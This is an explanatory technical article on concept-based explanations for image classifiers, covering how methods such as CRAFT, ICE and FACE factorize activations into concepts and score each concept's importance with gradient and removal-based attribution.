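# Estimating how much factorized concepts matter to an image classifier's decisions

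## Presence and importance of a concept

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Today's classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can work out why a photo got a particular label by reading those numbers. Concept-based explanation takes the values the network computes as it processes pictures, breaks them down into a small set of recurring patterns called concepts, and estimates how much each concept contributed to the label. Finding the concepts and estimating their contributions are separate tasks, because a concept can appear throughout a picture without affecting the label.

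In *CRAFT* (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization), Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) examine why a ResNet50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, labels the "Man on the Moon" photograph of an astronaut "shovel". An ordinary heatmap colours the regions with the most influence on the score, but it doesn't explain why those regions suggest a shovel. CRAFT splits the decision into concepts and gives each its own heatmap. The two most influential are "dirt", which is common in ImageNet's shovel pictures, and "ski pants", which people wear when they clear snow from a driveway. The training images probably included no astronaut's trousers, and ski pants were the nearest thing to them.

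Heatmaps are usually said to show the "where" and concepts the "what". The shift from heatmaps to concepts had a practical motive. Fel (2024) reports in *Sparks of Explainability* that, in tests with users, heatmaps were good enough to expose biases in simple settings but of little use in complicated ones.

Some of the astronaut story is guesswork, though. CRAFT outputs a direction in the network's internal space and a set of image crops that express it, and its calculations don't depend on what the concept is called. A person looked at the crops and wrote "ski pants", and the part about driveways is the researchers' interpretation. They acknowledge in their appendix that some concepts are hard to label clearly and that labelling can introduce confirmation bias.

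### An image as a sum of concepts

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. Cutting the network at one layer splits it into h, everything up to the cut, and g, everything after it, so the whole classifier is f(x) = g(h(x)), or f = g∘h. The p numbers at the cut are the activations, a = h(x). From these, g computes the logit of a class, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability. Most methods cut at the last layer, whose activations go straight into the final linear classifier (many papers call this the penultimate layer). In that case g is a weighted sum plus a constant.

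Now run n images through h and stack their activations as the rows of a table A, with n rows and p columns. The factorization approximates this table by the product of two much thinner ones:

A ≈ UVᵀ

V has k columns, one per concept, and each column is a direction in activation space. Together they form the concept bank, or dictionary. U has one row per image, and the k entries in a row are that image's concept coefficients: how strongly each concept is present in it. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), the variant that CRAFT uses, chooses U and V to minimize ½‖A − UVᵀ‖², half the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, and allows no negative entry in either table. For a single image this comes to

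a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_k v_k

so the activations are a pile of concepts in various amounts, and no concept can cancel another by entering with a minus sign. For a new image V stays fixed, and a small least-squares problem, again without negative values, gives the coefficients u.

The notation follows *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023). The CRAFT paper swaps g and h and writes W for the concept bank.

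In the 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues use the example of a photo of a St Bernard on a lawn, but give no numbers. This version uses invented numbers and only four activations, whereas a real last layer has hundreds or thousands. Its concept bank holds a dog's head, fur and grass.

| Concept | Direction v | Coefficient u | Added to the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0, 1, 0) |
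| Fur | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Grass | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 3 | (0, 3, 0, 6) |
| Sum | | | (2, 3.5, 1.5, 6) |

Suppose the true activations are (2.1, 3.7, 1.3, 5.9). Subtracting the sum from them leaves a residual of (0.1, 0.2, −0.2, −0.1), and no other choice of coefficients comes closer. Grass has a coefficient of 3 and the head has a coefficient of 1, so grass is far more strongly present. These coefficients can be compared only because the two directions have the same length, since doubling a direction and halving its coefficient leaves the product unchanged.

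### Presence without importance

The factorization does not show how much the grass mattered to the label, because the quantity that NMF minimizes depends on the activations but not on g, the second half of the classifier. If h stayed the same and g were replaced with a function that distinguishes lawns from beaches, the same factorization would still hold, but the importance of every concept in it might change.

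Suppose g computes the St Bernard logit as 3a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃ − a₄. One unit of the head direction then adds 7 to the logit, one unit of fur adds 3, and one unit of grass adds 2 − 2 = 0. With the coefficients in the table, the head contributes 7, the fur 1.5 and the grass nothing, for a total of 8.5. Deleting the grass while keeping the other coefficients fixed raises the squared reconstruction error from 0.1 to 45.1 but leaves the logit at 8.5. Deleting the head instead raises the error to only 5.1 but lowers the logit to 1.5. The grass therefore matters nine times as much as the head for reconstruction, but not at all for the St Bernard logit.

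The grass could have mattered, since classifiers sometimes rely on backgrounds, as this one did with the dirt under the astronaut. But U and V don't show which background mattered, because dirt and grass both appear there as directions with sizable coefficients.

Real networks behave like this too. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) examined Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, but it was unimportant for the label, while the "Police" lettering on the vehicle was important. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked. But asphalt was nearly always present in its class too, so a concept's frequency in a class doesn't establish its importance, and neither does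 the size of its coefficient.

The concepts can also miss something the classifier uses. When g is given the true St Bernard activations, the logit is 9.1, compared with 8.5 for the reconstructed ones. The residual accounts for that 0.6 difference, even though it looked negligible as reconstruction error. Scoring the three concepts can't reveal what the classifier used in the residual, because none of them covers it.

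Measuring importance therefore requires running g on the rebuilt activations uVᵀ, changing the coefficients, and recording how the logit changes. For one image, importance is how much concept i contributed to that image's score. For a class, it is how much the concept matters across all the images given that label. The two can differ a lot. The ski pants concept may explain the astronaut image's shovel score without mattering much across images labelled "shovel". Neither measure shows where the concept appears, because CRAFT averages the activations over all positions in the image before factorizing them. A coefficient can show that there is dirt in the picture, but tracing the dirt back to pixels takes a further step.

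### From hand-picked concepts to a common framework

The first method to quantify a concept's importance for a class, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), did not use factorization. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. In TCAV, a person chooses the concept. An analyst who suspects that stripes drive the "zebra" label collects pictures of striped things (30 from a search engine, in some of the experiments) and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of random pictures. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures whose zebra logit rises when their activations move slightly in that direction. This works well for testing hypotheses that someone already has, but an analyst is unlikely to think of testing whether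 ski pants matter for the "shovel" label.

Ghorbani and colleagues removed the need for a person to choose the concepts. Their method, ACE, cuts images of one class into segments at three levels of fineness, runs each segment through the network, and clusters segments with similar activations. After ACE removes outliers, it treats each cluster as a concept and scores its importance with TCAV, as before. Because a segment can belong to at most one cluster, ACE cannot describe a patch as part fur and part grass. There is also no way to tell how much a discarded segment contributed to the prediction.

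Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) criticized this loss of information in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Their method, ICE, replaces the clustering of segments with NMF on feature maps, the grids of activations that a convolutional network holds before it averages over positions. One can rebuild the activations from the factorization, pass them through g and measure how much the prediction changes. ICE also separates presence from importance by giving each concept a score for how strongly it occurs in an image and a weight for how much one unit of it contributes to the class. At the last layer, the weights are the same for every image (7, 3 and 0 in the St Bernard example), and the logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, the residual's contribution and a constant. ICE can therefore explain a single image,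 whereas ACE explained only whole classes.

CRAFT keeps the NMF but applies it to random crops of the images, after averaging over positions. Fel and colleagues argue that ICE would otherwise treat grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top as two concepts. It isn't clear why this would happen, since the ICE paper describes using one set of directions for all positions. CRAFT's other changes are easier to justify. It can break up a concept that nobody understands by factorizing again at an earlier layer. It also replaces the TCAV score with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the class score involves a given concept, and produces a separate heatmap for each concept, as in the astronaut photo.

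By 2023 there were several ways to extract concepts and a couple of ways to score them, mostly paired for historical reasons. Fel and colleagues' unifying framework separated the two steps. Clustering, principal component analysis and NMF all minimize the same error, ‖A − UVᵀ‖², under different constraints on U and V, a problem known in other fields as dictionary learning. Importance scoring is a form of attribution, which assigns each input of a function a share of responsibility for its output. Dozens of attribution methods already existed for producing image heatmaps, and the same methods can score concepts if the k coefficients replace the pixels as inputs. The derivative in TCAV and the Sobol indices in CRAFT are two such methods, and the paper added seven others for scoring concepts. The framework scores concepts for each image, and class scores can be built from these.

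None of this addressed the leak through the residual, since extraction still ignored g. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this leak can reduce accuracy. They took images that a ResNet-34 always classified correctly, replaced the activations with their NMF reconstructions, and ran the rest of the network on them. With CRAFT's concepts, accuracy on the class "Train" fell to 40%. To reduce this loss, they added a term to the NMF objective that penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions from the real activations and those from the reconstructions. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are the same.

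Their comparison on ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class, is a neat illustration of how little reconstruction guarantees.

| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

Ranking the methods by how well they preserved the predictions exactly reverses their ranking by how well they rebuilt the activations. The pattern is less clear on COCO, another photo collection, where ICE and CRAFT scored almost the same on predictions (0.596 and 0.600) although CRAFT's reconstruction error was about 1.5 times as large. Bhusal and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they did not check with human subjects whether the extra term leaves the concepts as easy to understand.

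FACE still has to score its concepts after finding them, because a concept bank can preserve the prediction perfectly without identifying which of its 25 concepts the prediction depended on. It scores them with the same Sobol indices as CRAFT.

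## Extracting the concepts and splitting unclear ones

Only concepts in the bank can receive importance scores. If a picture contains grass but the bank has no concept for it, part of its effect on the activations ends up in the residual, and the rest inflates the coefficients of concepts that overlap with grass. In the St Bernard example, dropping grass from the bank and refitting the other two concepts raises the fur coefficient from 0.5 to about 2.17, because fur and grass both use the second activation. Fur's apparent contribution to the logit then rises from 1.5 to 6.5, even though the photo and classifier are unchanged.

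### One objective, four constraints

The extraction methods that Fel and colleagues unified in 2023 all minimize ‖A − UVᵀ‖² and differ only in their constraints on U and V.

| Method | Constraint | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Each row of U holds a single 1 and otherwise zeros | ACE |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The columns of V have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other | An alternative tested for ICE |
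| NMF | U and V have no negative entries | ICE, CRAFT |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network ψ computes U from A, with a limit on the number of non-zero coefficients | A trial in the 2023 framework |

K-means replaces each image's activations with the average of its cluster. An average of real activations usually lies close to some of them, so g receives a fairly ordinary input. But each image gets only one concept, so the rest of its content is lost. Suppose the three St Bernard directions served as cluster centres. The nearest centre to the photo is grass, and the rebuilt activations are (0, 1, 0, 2). These give a St Bernard logit of 0, whereas the photo's true logit is 9.1, and no scoring method can recover the dog's head from them.

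PCA has the loosest constraint of the three classical methods. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other set of k directions gives a smaller squared error. However, its directions and coefficients can be negative, which causes a problem when we remove a concept to measure how much it mattered. For example, if an image has only two activations, (3, 1), and the concepts are the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), not scaled to unit length, then (3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). Removing the first concept leaves (1, −1). In most of these networks, no image could produce that −1, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

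Negative inputs may not do much harm at the last layer, where g is a weighted sum and handles them like any other number. At an earlier layer, g contains further non-linear steps that received no negative inputs in training, so its output for them is hard to predict.

NMF rules this out, because the sum of what remains has no negative entries, whichever coefficients someone shrinks or deletes. The result may still be unrealistic. Activations for a dog's head with no fur and no background might be as unlike those of any photograph as negative activations are.

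PCA has another weakness that affects importance estimates. It normally subtracts the average activations before looking for the directions in which images vary most. Fel and colleagues point out that a dog's head present in every dog picture adds nothing to this variation, so PCA may give it no direction of its own. Yet the classifier could easily rely most on a feature that every picture of a class shares. Subtracting the average also means that setting every coefficient to zero gives the average picture of the class, not a picture without concepts.

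The sparse autoencoder is the most flexible option, and PCA and K-means are special cases of it. Its network ψ learns to output the coefficients, and V turns them back into activations through a weighted sum. The version in the framework's appendix has three layers and ends in 10 concepts, with a ReLU after each layer, so the coefficients cannot be negative. V has no such restriction, so removing a concept can leave negative activations, as with PCA. Computing the coefficients for a new image takes a single pass through ψ instead of a separate optimization. Fel and colleagues show example crops from the autoencoder for the class "rabbit", but they did not include it in their measurements.

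### How much the concepts leave out

The measurements cover PCA, K-means and NMF on the last layers of three networks, using 10 ImageNet classes with 16,000 images per class. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photos per class, so these images are presumably crops. The results for ResNet50 were as follows.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
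| Sparsity | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Stability (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between real and rebuilt distributions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from rebuilt to nearest real activations | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The sparsity figures don't fit their definition. Fel and colleagues define sparsity as the share of coefficients that are not zero, but K-means gives each image exactly one non-zero coefficient, so its reported sparsity of 0.95 can't be that share. If the figures are shares of zeros instead, 0.95 implies about 20 concepts, and the 0.00 for PCA is correct because PCA hardly ever produces an exact zero. NMF then used about 11 of the 20 concepts for an average ResNet50 image, which is fairly many for a method that people value for its short explanations. It used six or seven on EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2.

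To measure stability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the data, matched each direction with its nearest counterpart in the other runs and compared the angles. They call the result a cosine similarity but treat lower values as better, so it must be a distance. If it is one minus the cosine, NMF's 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees and PCA's 0.38 to about 52 degrees. PCA may have done poorly because, when two directions account for nearly the same amount of variation, swapping a few images is enough to rotate both.

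The last two rows measure how closely the rebuilt activations resemble real ones, first as a population and then individually. NMF does reasonably well on both. But these reconstructions include every concept, whereas importance scoring removes or weakens concepts, and none of the five measures covers the resulting activations.

The differences between the three methods are small compared with what they all leave out. If the relative error is the usual ratio ‖A − UVᵀ‖/‖A‖, the norm of NMF's residual is more than half that of the activations, and its squared norm is about a third of theirs. The invented St Bernard example had a ratio of 0.04, so it made the factorization look far too accurate. The other networks have larger NMF errors than ResNet50, at 0.63 for EfficientNetV2 and 0.75 for MobileNetV2.

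Replacing NMF with another linear method wouldn't reduce the error much, because PCA's 0.54 is close to the lowest error that any bank of that size can reach, and NMF's is only 0.03 higher. The non-negativity constraint therefore adds little error. Most of the residual comes from describing the 2,048 activations in a ResNet50's last layer with only about 20 directions. A larger bank would leave a smaller residual, but someone would have to look through more concepts. How much of the logit is lost with the residual also depends on g.

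Zhang and colleagues had earlier found the same order when they looked at predictions instead of activations. They built ICE with each of the three methods, using 5 to 50 concepts, and compared the predictions from rebuilt activations with the original predictions for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species. PCA was the most faithful, NMF came close and clustering was the worst. All three improved with more concepts.

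Reconstruction alone therefore gives no reason to prefer NMF to PCA. The case for NMF depends on whether people can understand the concepts, which Zhang and colleagues tested with 157 participants. Each participant saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates of the same class, each shown as a row of example images. Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

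| Classifier and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA every time (p < 0.001). Its lead over clustering was significant only for Inception-V3 (p = 0.019), so the evidence that NMF concepts are easier to recognize than clusters is weak. On the first classifier, participants who saw PCA concepts were right half as often as those who saw NMF concepts, yet they reported about the same confidence (78.3% and 77.7%). Asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them is evidently a poor test of whether they understand it.

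NMF reconstructs slightly less accurately than PCA and is somewhat less stable than K-means, but it can represent an image with several concepts that people recognize. Fel and colleagues repeated their measurements at four depths of the ResNet50 and found that extraction generally worked best at the last layer, where the importance scores were also most faithful.

### CRAFT's procedure

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues build the concept bank for one class at a time:

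1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class, whatever their correct labels are.
2. Cut random crops from these images and enlarge them to the network's input size.
3. Run the crops through h and average each activation over all positions. Each crop becomes one row of A.
4. Factorize A with NMF. The paper uses 25 concepts in all its experiments.
5. To code a new image x, keep V fixed and find the coefficients u ≥ 0 that minimize ½‖h(x) − uVᵀ‖².

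The first step, which is easy to get wrong, is to collect all the images the network assigns to a class, whether or not it is right. For "shovel", these include the astronaut. Using only correctly labelled shovels would exclude the mistakes that most need explaining. Bhusal and colleagues extract FACE's concepts only from correctly classified images, so their results describe how the network behaves when it is right.

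Crops replace the segments used in ACE, which cuts along the outlines of regions in the image and fills the space around each segment with a constant colour. This fill can affect the activations, and the network wasn't trained on such images. Crops are closer to its training data, because current training methods routinely use them. The drawback, which the paper doesn't discuss at length, is that random rectangles are cut without regard to object boundaries. A crop may well contain half an ear and some lawn, which NMF then has to separate by comparing the crop with thousands of others.

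People can also look at the crops to interpret the concepts. For the class "chain saw", the crops with the highest coefficients seem to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Only the engine and the blade are parts of a chain saw. The rest often appear in the pictures with it, as the grass does behind the St Bernard.

Each class has its own concept bank. The banks for all of ImageNet contain 25,000 directions in a 2,048-dimensional space, so many of them must overlap. A "grass" concept from the St Bernard bank and one from the "golf ball" bank are separate directions, and CRAFT has no step to merge them.

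At the solution of the last step, a least-squares fit, the residual is perpendicular to every concept with a positive coefficient. Adding some of a concept whose coefficient is zero would not reduce the error. The St Bernard residual, (0.1, 0.2, −0.2, −0.1), is perpendicular to the head, fur and grass directions, and in that sense no concept covers it. It still changes the logit because it isn't perpendicular to the weights in g. CRAFT later differentiates through this least-squares step to find which pixels a coefficient depends on.

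ICE factorizes the activations before averaging over positions. In a ResNet50, the final feature map of an ordinary ImageNet image is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 activations at each position. Zhang and colleagues treat every position as a separate row, so each image has 49 rows and gets 49 values per concept. Each concept's values form a coarse heatmap, which ICE enlarges and lays over the image. Averaging them gives one coefficient per concept for the whole image, because averaging and multiplying by V give the same result in either order.

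ICE gives each concept's location without extra work, but its coefficients are harder to interpret. By the final layer, the activations at one position depend on a large area of the image around it, and neighbouring positions share most of that area. In CRAFT, a crop's activations depend only on the crop, so if a crop of jeans has a high coefficient, the jeans were enough to produce it. In ICE, a highlighted patch of jeans could have a high coefficient partly because of the chain saw next to it.

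### More than one solution

NMF can return different concept banks for the same activations, depending on the starting values of U and V. Finding the best U and V together is a hard problem with many local minima, and tables of this size are too large to solve exactly. But if one of the two is fixed, finding the other is a least-squares problem with a single minimum value. CRAFT therefore improves U with V fixed, then V with U fixed, and repeats this until neither changes.

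Several concept banks can fit the same activations equally well, so even a perfect solver wouldn't determine which one to use. Suppose three images have the activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). A bank with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a bank with the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) both rebuild all three activations exactly, without negative numbers.

If the logit is the first activation, it equals 1 for the third image. With the first bank, the first concept contributes all of it and the second contributes nothing. With the second bank, both coefficients are ⅓, and the concepts contribute ⅔ and ⅓. The second concept's share rises from zero to a third of the logit, although the classifier and the quality of the reconstruction are unchanged. This is a worse problem than the freedom to double a direction and halve its coefficient, which doesn't change any concept's contribution.

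Only experiments can show how often this happens with real activations. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT isn't guaranteed to give a unique answer, but they are reassured by the low variation between their runs. They used five random seeds and measured how the logit changed as they removed or added concepts in order of importance. Two quite different concept banks could produce similar curves. The stability figure in the 2023 framework is more relevant because it compares the directions themselves, and an average angle of around 31 degrees between matched concepts isn't negligible. Some of that angle comes from using different images each time, so the figure overstates the ambiguity for a fixed set of images.

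A sensible precaution is to run the factorization several times and distrust any concept that doesn't recur. The CRAFT paper suggests another remedy: adding sparsity constraints or other penalties to the objective so that fewer concept banks qualify as solutions. In a related argument for FACE, Bhusal and colleagues cite a general result that unsupervised learning can't identify the meaningful factors behind data without some extra assumption. They take that assumption from the classifier's predictions.

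### FACE: fitting the predictions as well

FACE minimizes

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

where p contains the class probabilities that g gives for the real activations and q those for the rebuilt ones. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. With λ = 0 this is ordinary NMF. Otherwise, among banks that rebuild the activations about equally well, the objective favours one that leaves the predictions alone. The usual NMF solvers can't handle the extra term, so FACE takes small gradient steps and resets any negative entry to zero.

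The residual may be no smaller than before, but FACE is designed to push it into directions that don't affect g's output. In tests by Bhusal and colleagues, the ResNet-34 classified every image correctly from FACE's reconstructions, even for the class "Train", where CRAFT had done badly. On ImageNet, FACE lowered the KL divergence only modestly for ResNet-34, as shown earlier, but for MobileNetV2 the divergence fell from 0.400 with CRAFT to 0.221 with FACE. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the researchers sorted into four classes such as "gray hair", it fell from 0.110 to 0.021 for ResNet-34.

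Removing the concepts that FACE ranked highest also had more effect than removing those ranked highest by CRAFT or ICE. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484, where a higher score means that accuracy collapses sooner.

Bhusal and colleagues also use Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that the absolute differences between p and q, added up over all classes, don't exceed √(2 · KL). The bound is correct but weak at the values they obtained. A KL divergence of 0.220 allows a total difference of 0.66, so the probability of a single class could be off by as much as 33 percentage points on average. CRAFT's 0.240 allows 35 points. The bound is more informative for the portraits, at about 10 points for FACE and 23 for CRAFT.

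FACE preserves the classifier's probabilities, but most importance scores measure effects on logits. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A KL divergence of zero therefore guarantees the right probabilities but not the right logits. Someone who scores concepts by their effect on the St Bernard logit could still miss a part of that logit that comes from the residual.

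The KL term can't account for all of FACE's lead over CRAFT. CRAFT's NMF minimizes only reconstruction error, so adding another objective should not reduce that error. Yet FACE had a smaller reconstruction error than CRAFT in four of the six combinations of network and dataset (for example, 0.375 against 0.498 for ResNet-34 on the portraits). Something else must differ between them, perhaps the solver or its starting point, and that difference may also have improved the predictions.

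Bhusal and colleagues provide better evidence for the KL term by varying its weight, λ, within FACE. On ImageNet and COCO, a small weight of 10⁻⁵ improved the faithfulness scores, but they dropped sharply from about 10³ upwards. On the portraits, the scores kept improving up to 10⁵. The paper therefore uses 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO and 10⁵ for the portraits. This ten-billion-fold difference makes it awkward to apply FACE to a new dataset. Bhusal and colleagues also varied the number of concepts from 5 to 50. Faithfulness on ImageNet and COCO rose steeply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off, which gives some support to CRAFT's choice of 25.

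The two methods can also identify different concepts as most important to the same network. For "rabbit", CRAFT's top concept was the head and FACE's was the fur on the body. For "gray hair", CRAFT identified hair and FACE identified facial features, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. They may be right, and relying on wrinkles to detect gray hair would be a typical shortcut. But NMF has more than one solution, so a different top concept could reflect a different way of dividing up the same activations. Covering the faces in the photos and checking whether the label changes would be a more direct test.

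### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Some concepts remain unclear however well the bank fits, because their crops don't seem to have anything in common. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the layer being factorized. A classifier's final layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so during training the activations of each class draw closer together as they approach the output, which is called neural collapse. Features that were distinct halfway through the network may have merged by the last layer, and no factorization of that layer can separate them.

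CRAFT separates merged concepts by going back to a layer where they haven't merged yet. In the paper's example, the first factorization uses crops from the images that the network labels "parachute". If the crops for some concept C don't form a recognizable group, CRAFT keeps only the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for C, takes their activations from an earlier layer and factorizes those. This splits C into sub-concepts C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, each with its own crops. If C₁ is still unclear, the same procedure can split it again.

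Fel and colleagues also regard the usual extraction as a case of splitting. The images of one class form a single group at the logits, and factorizing the previous layer splits that group.

A person decides when a concept is unclear and when to stop splitting by looking at the crops, which leaves some room to keep splitting until the result looks familiar. The sub-concepts come from a separate factorization of other activations, based on a tenth of the crops, so there is no reason to expect their coefficients or importance scores to sum to those of the original concept C. Scoring them also means running a longer and less linear part of the network as g. Going back a layer loses some of the extraction quality measured at the end of the network in 2023.

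Fel and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether splitting makes concepts clearer. The 73 volunteers included 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 with no expertise in it. In the first experiment, participants saw five crops from one class, four of which belonged to the same concept, and had to pick the one that didn't. Each participant did this 15 times with concepts and 15 times with sub-concepts. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

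| Correct intruder found | Concepts | Sub-concepts | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 |
| Laypeople | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 |

The concepts were already fairly coherent before splitting, and the improvement was five or six percentage points. The improvement could be due to chance for experts, and is only just statistically significant for laypeople at the usual 0.05 threshold.

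In the second experiment, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group suited it better. Experts picked the sub-concept 76.1% of the time and laypeople 75.0% (p < 0.001 for both). This result is much stronger than the first but less surprising, because a sub-concept is a narrower group that contains the crop, so it will tend to look more like the crop however the group is found. Neither experiment compared CRAFT's sub-concepts with those from a second factorization at the original layer, so it is unclear whether going back to an earlier layer helps or whether any smaller group would work as well.

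## Scoring concepts by gradients and by removal

With the concept bank V fixed, the second half of the classifier becomes a function of k numbers. V turns the coefficients u into activations, and g turns the activations into a logit:

u ↦ g(uVᵀ)

Fel and colleagues apply attribution methods to this function, using the coefficients u as inputs instead of pixels. Each method returns one score per concept. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, coding with CRAFT reduces the number of input values from 150,528 to 25. The output can be a logit or any other single number that depends on the activations, such as the similarity between a picture and a sentence.

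Scoring takes little compute because h and the least-squares fit that finds u each run once per image, and only g has to run repeatedly.

This function leaves out the residual, so for the St Bernard it explains the logit of 8.5 from the rebuilt activations rather than the true 9.1. One could add the residual r back as a constant and explain g(uVᵀ + r). At the last layer, this doesn't change the effect of removing a concept. At an earlier layer it might, because the residual can switch a ReLU on or off. Adding the residual also brings back the negative activations that NMF was meant to prevent. For example, removing the head and the fur from the St Bernard would leave −0.2 in the third activation.

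In the formulas below, g(u) is short for g(uVᵀ), and ∂ᵢg is the derivative of the logit with respect to concept i's coefficient.

### Slopes at a single point

The simplest score is the directional derivative ∂ᵢg(u), the slope of g in the direction vᵢ. It measures how fast the logit rises as the amount of concept i increases. In the St Bernard example, it is 7 for the head, 3 for the fur and 0 for the grass. Doubling the length of vᵢ also doubles the derivative. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in TCAV by giving every direction a length of 1.

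TCAV turns the derivative into a score for a class by counting signs:

TCAV score = (class images with a positive derivative) ÷ (all class images)

If the "striped" direction raises the zebra logit in 900 of 1,000 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9. A slope of 0.001 counts as much as a slope of 100, although Kim and colleagues note that one could also use the slopes' sizes. At the last layer, a fixed direction has the same slope for every image, so its score can only be 0 or 1. The St Bernard's head and fur would both score 1, even though a unit of the head adds more than twice as much to the logit as a unit of the fur.

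Even a direction learned from random pictures gets a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the "striped" classifier many times, typically 500, against different sets of random pictures, and keep the concept only if a t-test rules out an average score of 0.5. NMF doesn't use random comparison pictures, so the nearest equivalent would be to repeat the factorization with other images or starting values.

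In ICE, Zhang and colleagues average the derivatives instead of counting their signs. They nudge the activations by a small amount ε in both directions, divide the change in the logit by 2ε, and take the mean over images and positions. This takes the size of each derivative into account, but opposite effects can cancel out. A concept with a slope of 2 in half the images and −2 in the other half would score zero.

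None of these scores depends directly on how much of the concept an image contains. Gradient times input includes this amount by multiplying the derivative by the concept's coefficient, giving uᵢ ∂ᵢg(u). The St Bernard's scores become 7, 1.5 and 0, which are the concepts' contributions to its logit. Rescaling a concept's direction no longer changes its score, because the coefficient shrinks by the same factor as the derivative grows.

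Gradient times input also estimates how much the logit would fall without the concept, assuming the slope stays the same as the concept's activation falls to zero. That assumption fails when the concept's effect levels off. Suppose the logit is min(u, 1), where u is the concept's activation. At u = 3 the slope is zero, so the score is too, but removing the concept would lower the logit by 1.

### Averaging the slope

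Integrated gradients deals with levelling off by averaging the slope over a path from a baseline u′ to the image's coefficients:

(uᵢ − uᵢ′) × average of ∂ᵢg(u′ + α(u − u′)) for α from 0 to 1

Fel and colleagues use a baseline of zero, so the path starts with no concepts present and increases them all in proportion. For min(u, 1) at u = 3, the slope is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 after that. The average slope is ⅓, so the score is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is correct.

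The scores also satisfy completeness, which means they add up to g(u) − g(u′), the difference between the logits for the image and the baseline. In practice a computer averages over a finite number of points. Fel and colleagues use 30, with the trapezoidal rule, which gives the two end points half weight. For pixels, *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) cites 50 to 300 steps as the standard range. Thirty may well be enough for 25 concepts and a short g. Completeness offers a partial check, since the path needs more points if the scores don't add up to the difference.

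SmoothGrad adds random noise δ to the coefficients u, computes the slope ∂ᵢg(u + δ), and averages it over many draws. VarGrad uses the same draws but takes the variance of the slopes. Fel and colleagues use 30 draws for both, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

The same noise is negligible for a coefficient of 3 but very large for one of 0.05. NMF also sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the noise pushes about half of those below zero, which may produce negative activations.

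VarGrad measures how much a concept's gradient varies, so a concept with a large but constant gradient scores zero. At the last layer every gradient is constant, so all concepts score zero. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both ignore how much of the concept is present.

### Removing concepts

Occlusion needs no gradients. It sets one coefficient to zero, runs g again and records the drop in the logit:

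g(u) − g(u with uᵢ = 0)

Occluding a concept requires choosing only a replacement value, whereas occluding pixels also requires choosing the size and shape of the patch to cover, and a single object may extend over several patches. Occlusion directly measures the effect that gradient times input estimates, but only for removing one concept at a time.

RISE removes many concepts at once. It draws random masks m, multiplies each coefficient by its mask entry, and runs g on the result. The score of concept i is the average logit over the masks that keep it in full:

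average of g(u ⊙ m) over masks with mᵢ = 1

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Fel and colleagues define the mask entries as uniform between 0 and 1, which can't be quite right, since such an entry almost never equals exactly 1. The formula makes sense with masks of zeros and ones. RISE scores also have no natural zero. A concept with no influence gets the average logit over all masks, so one should compare scores with that average.

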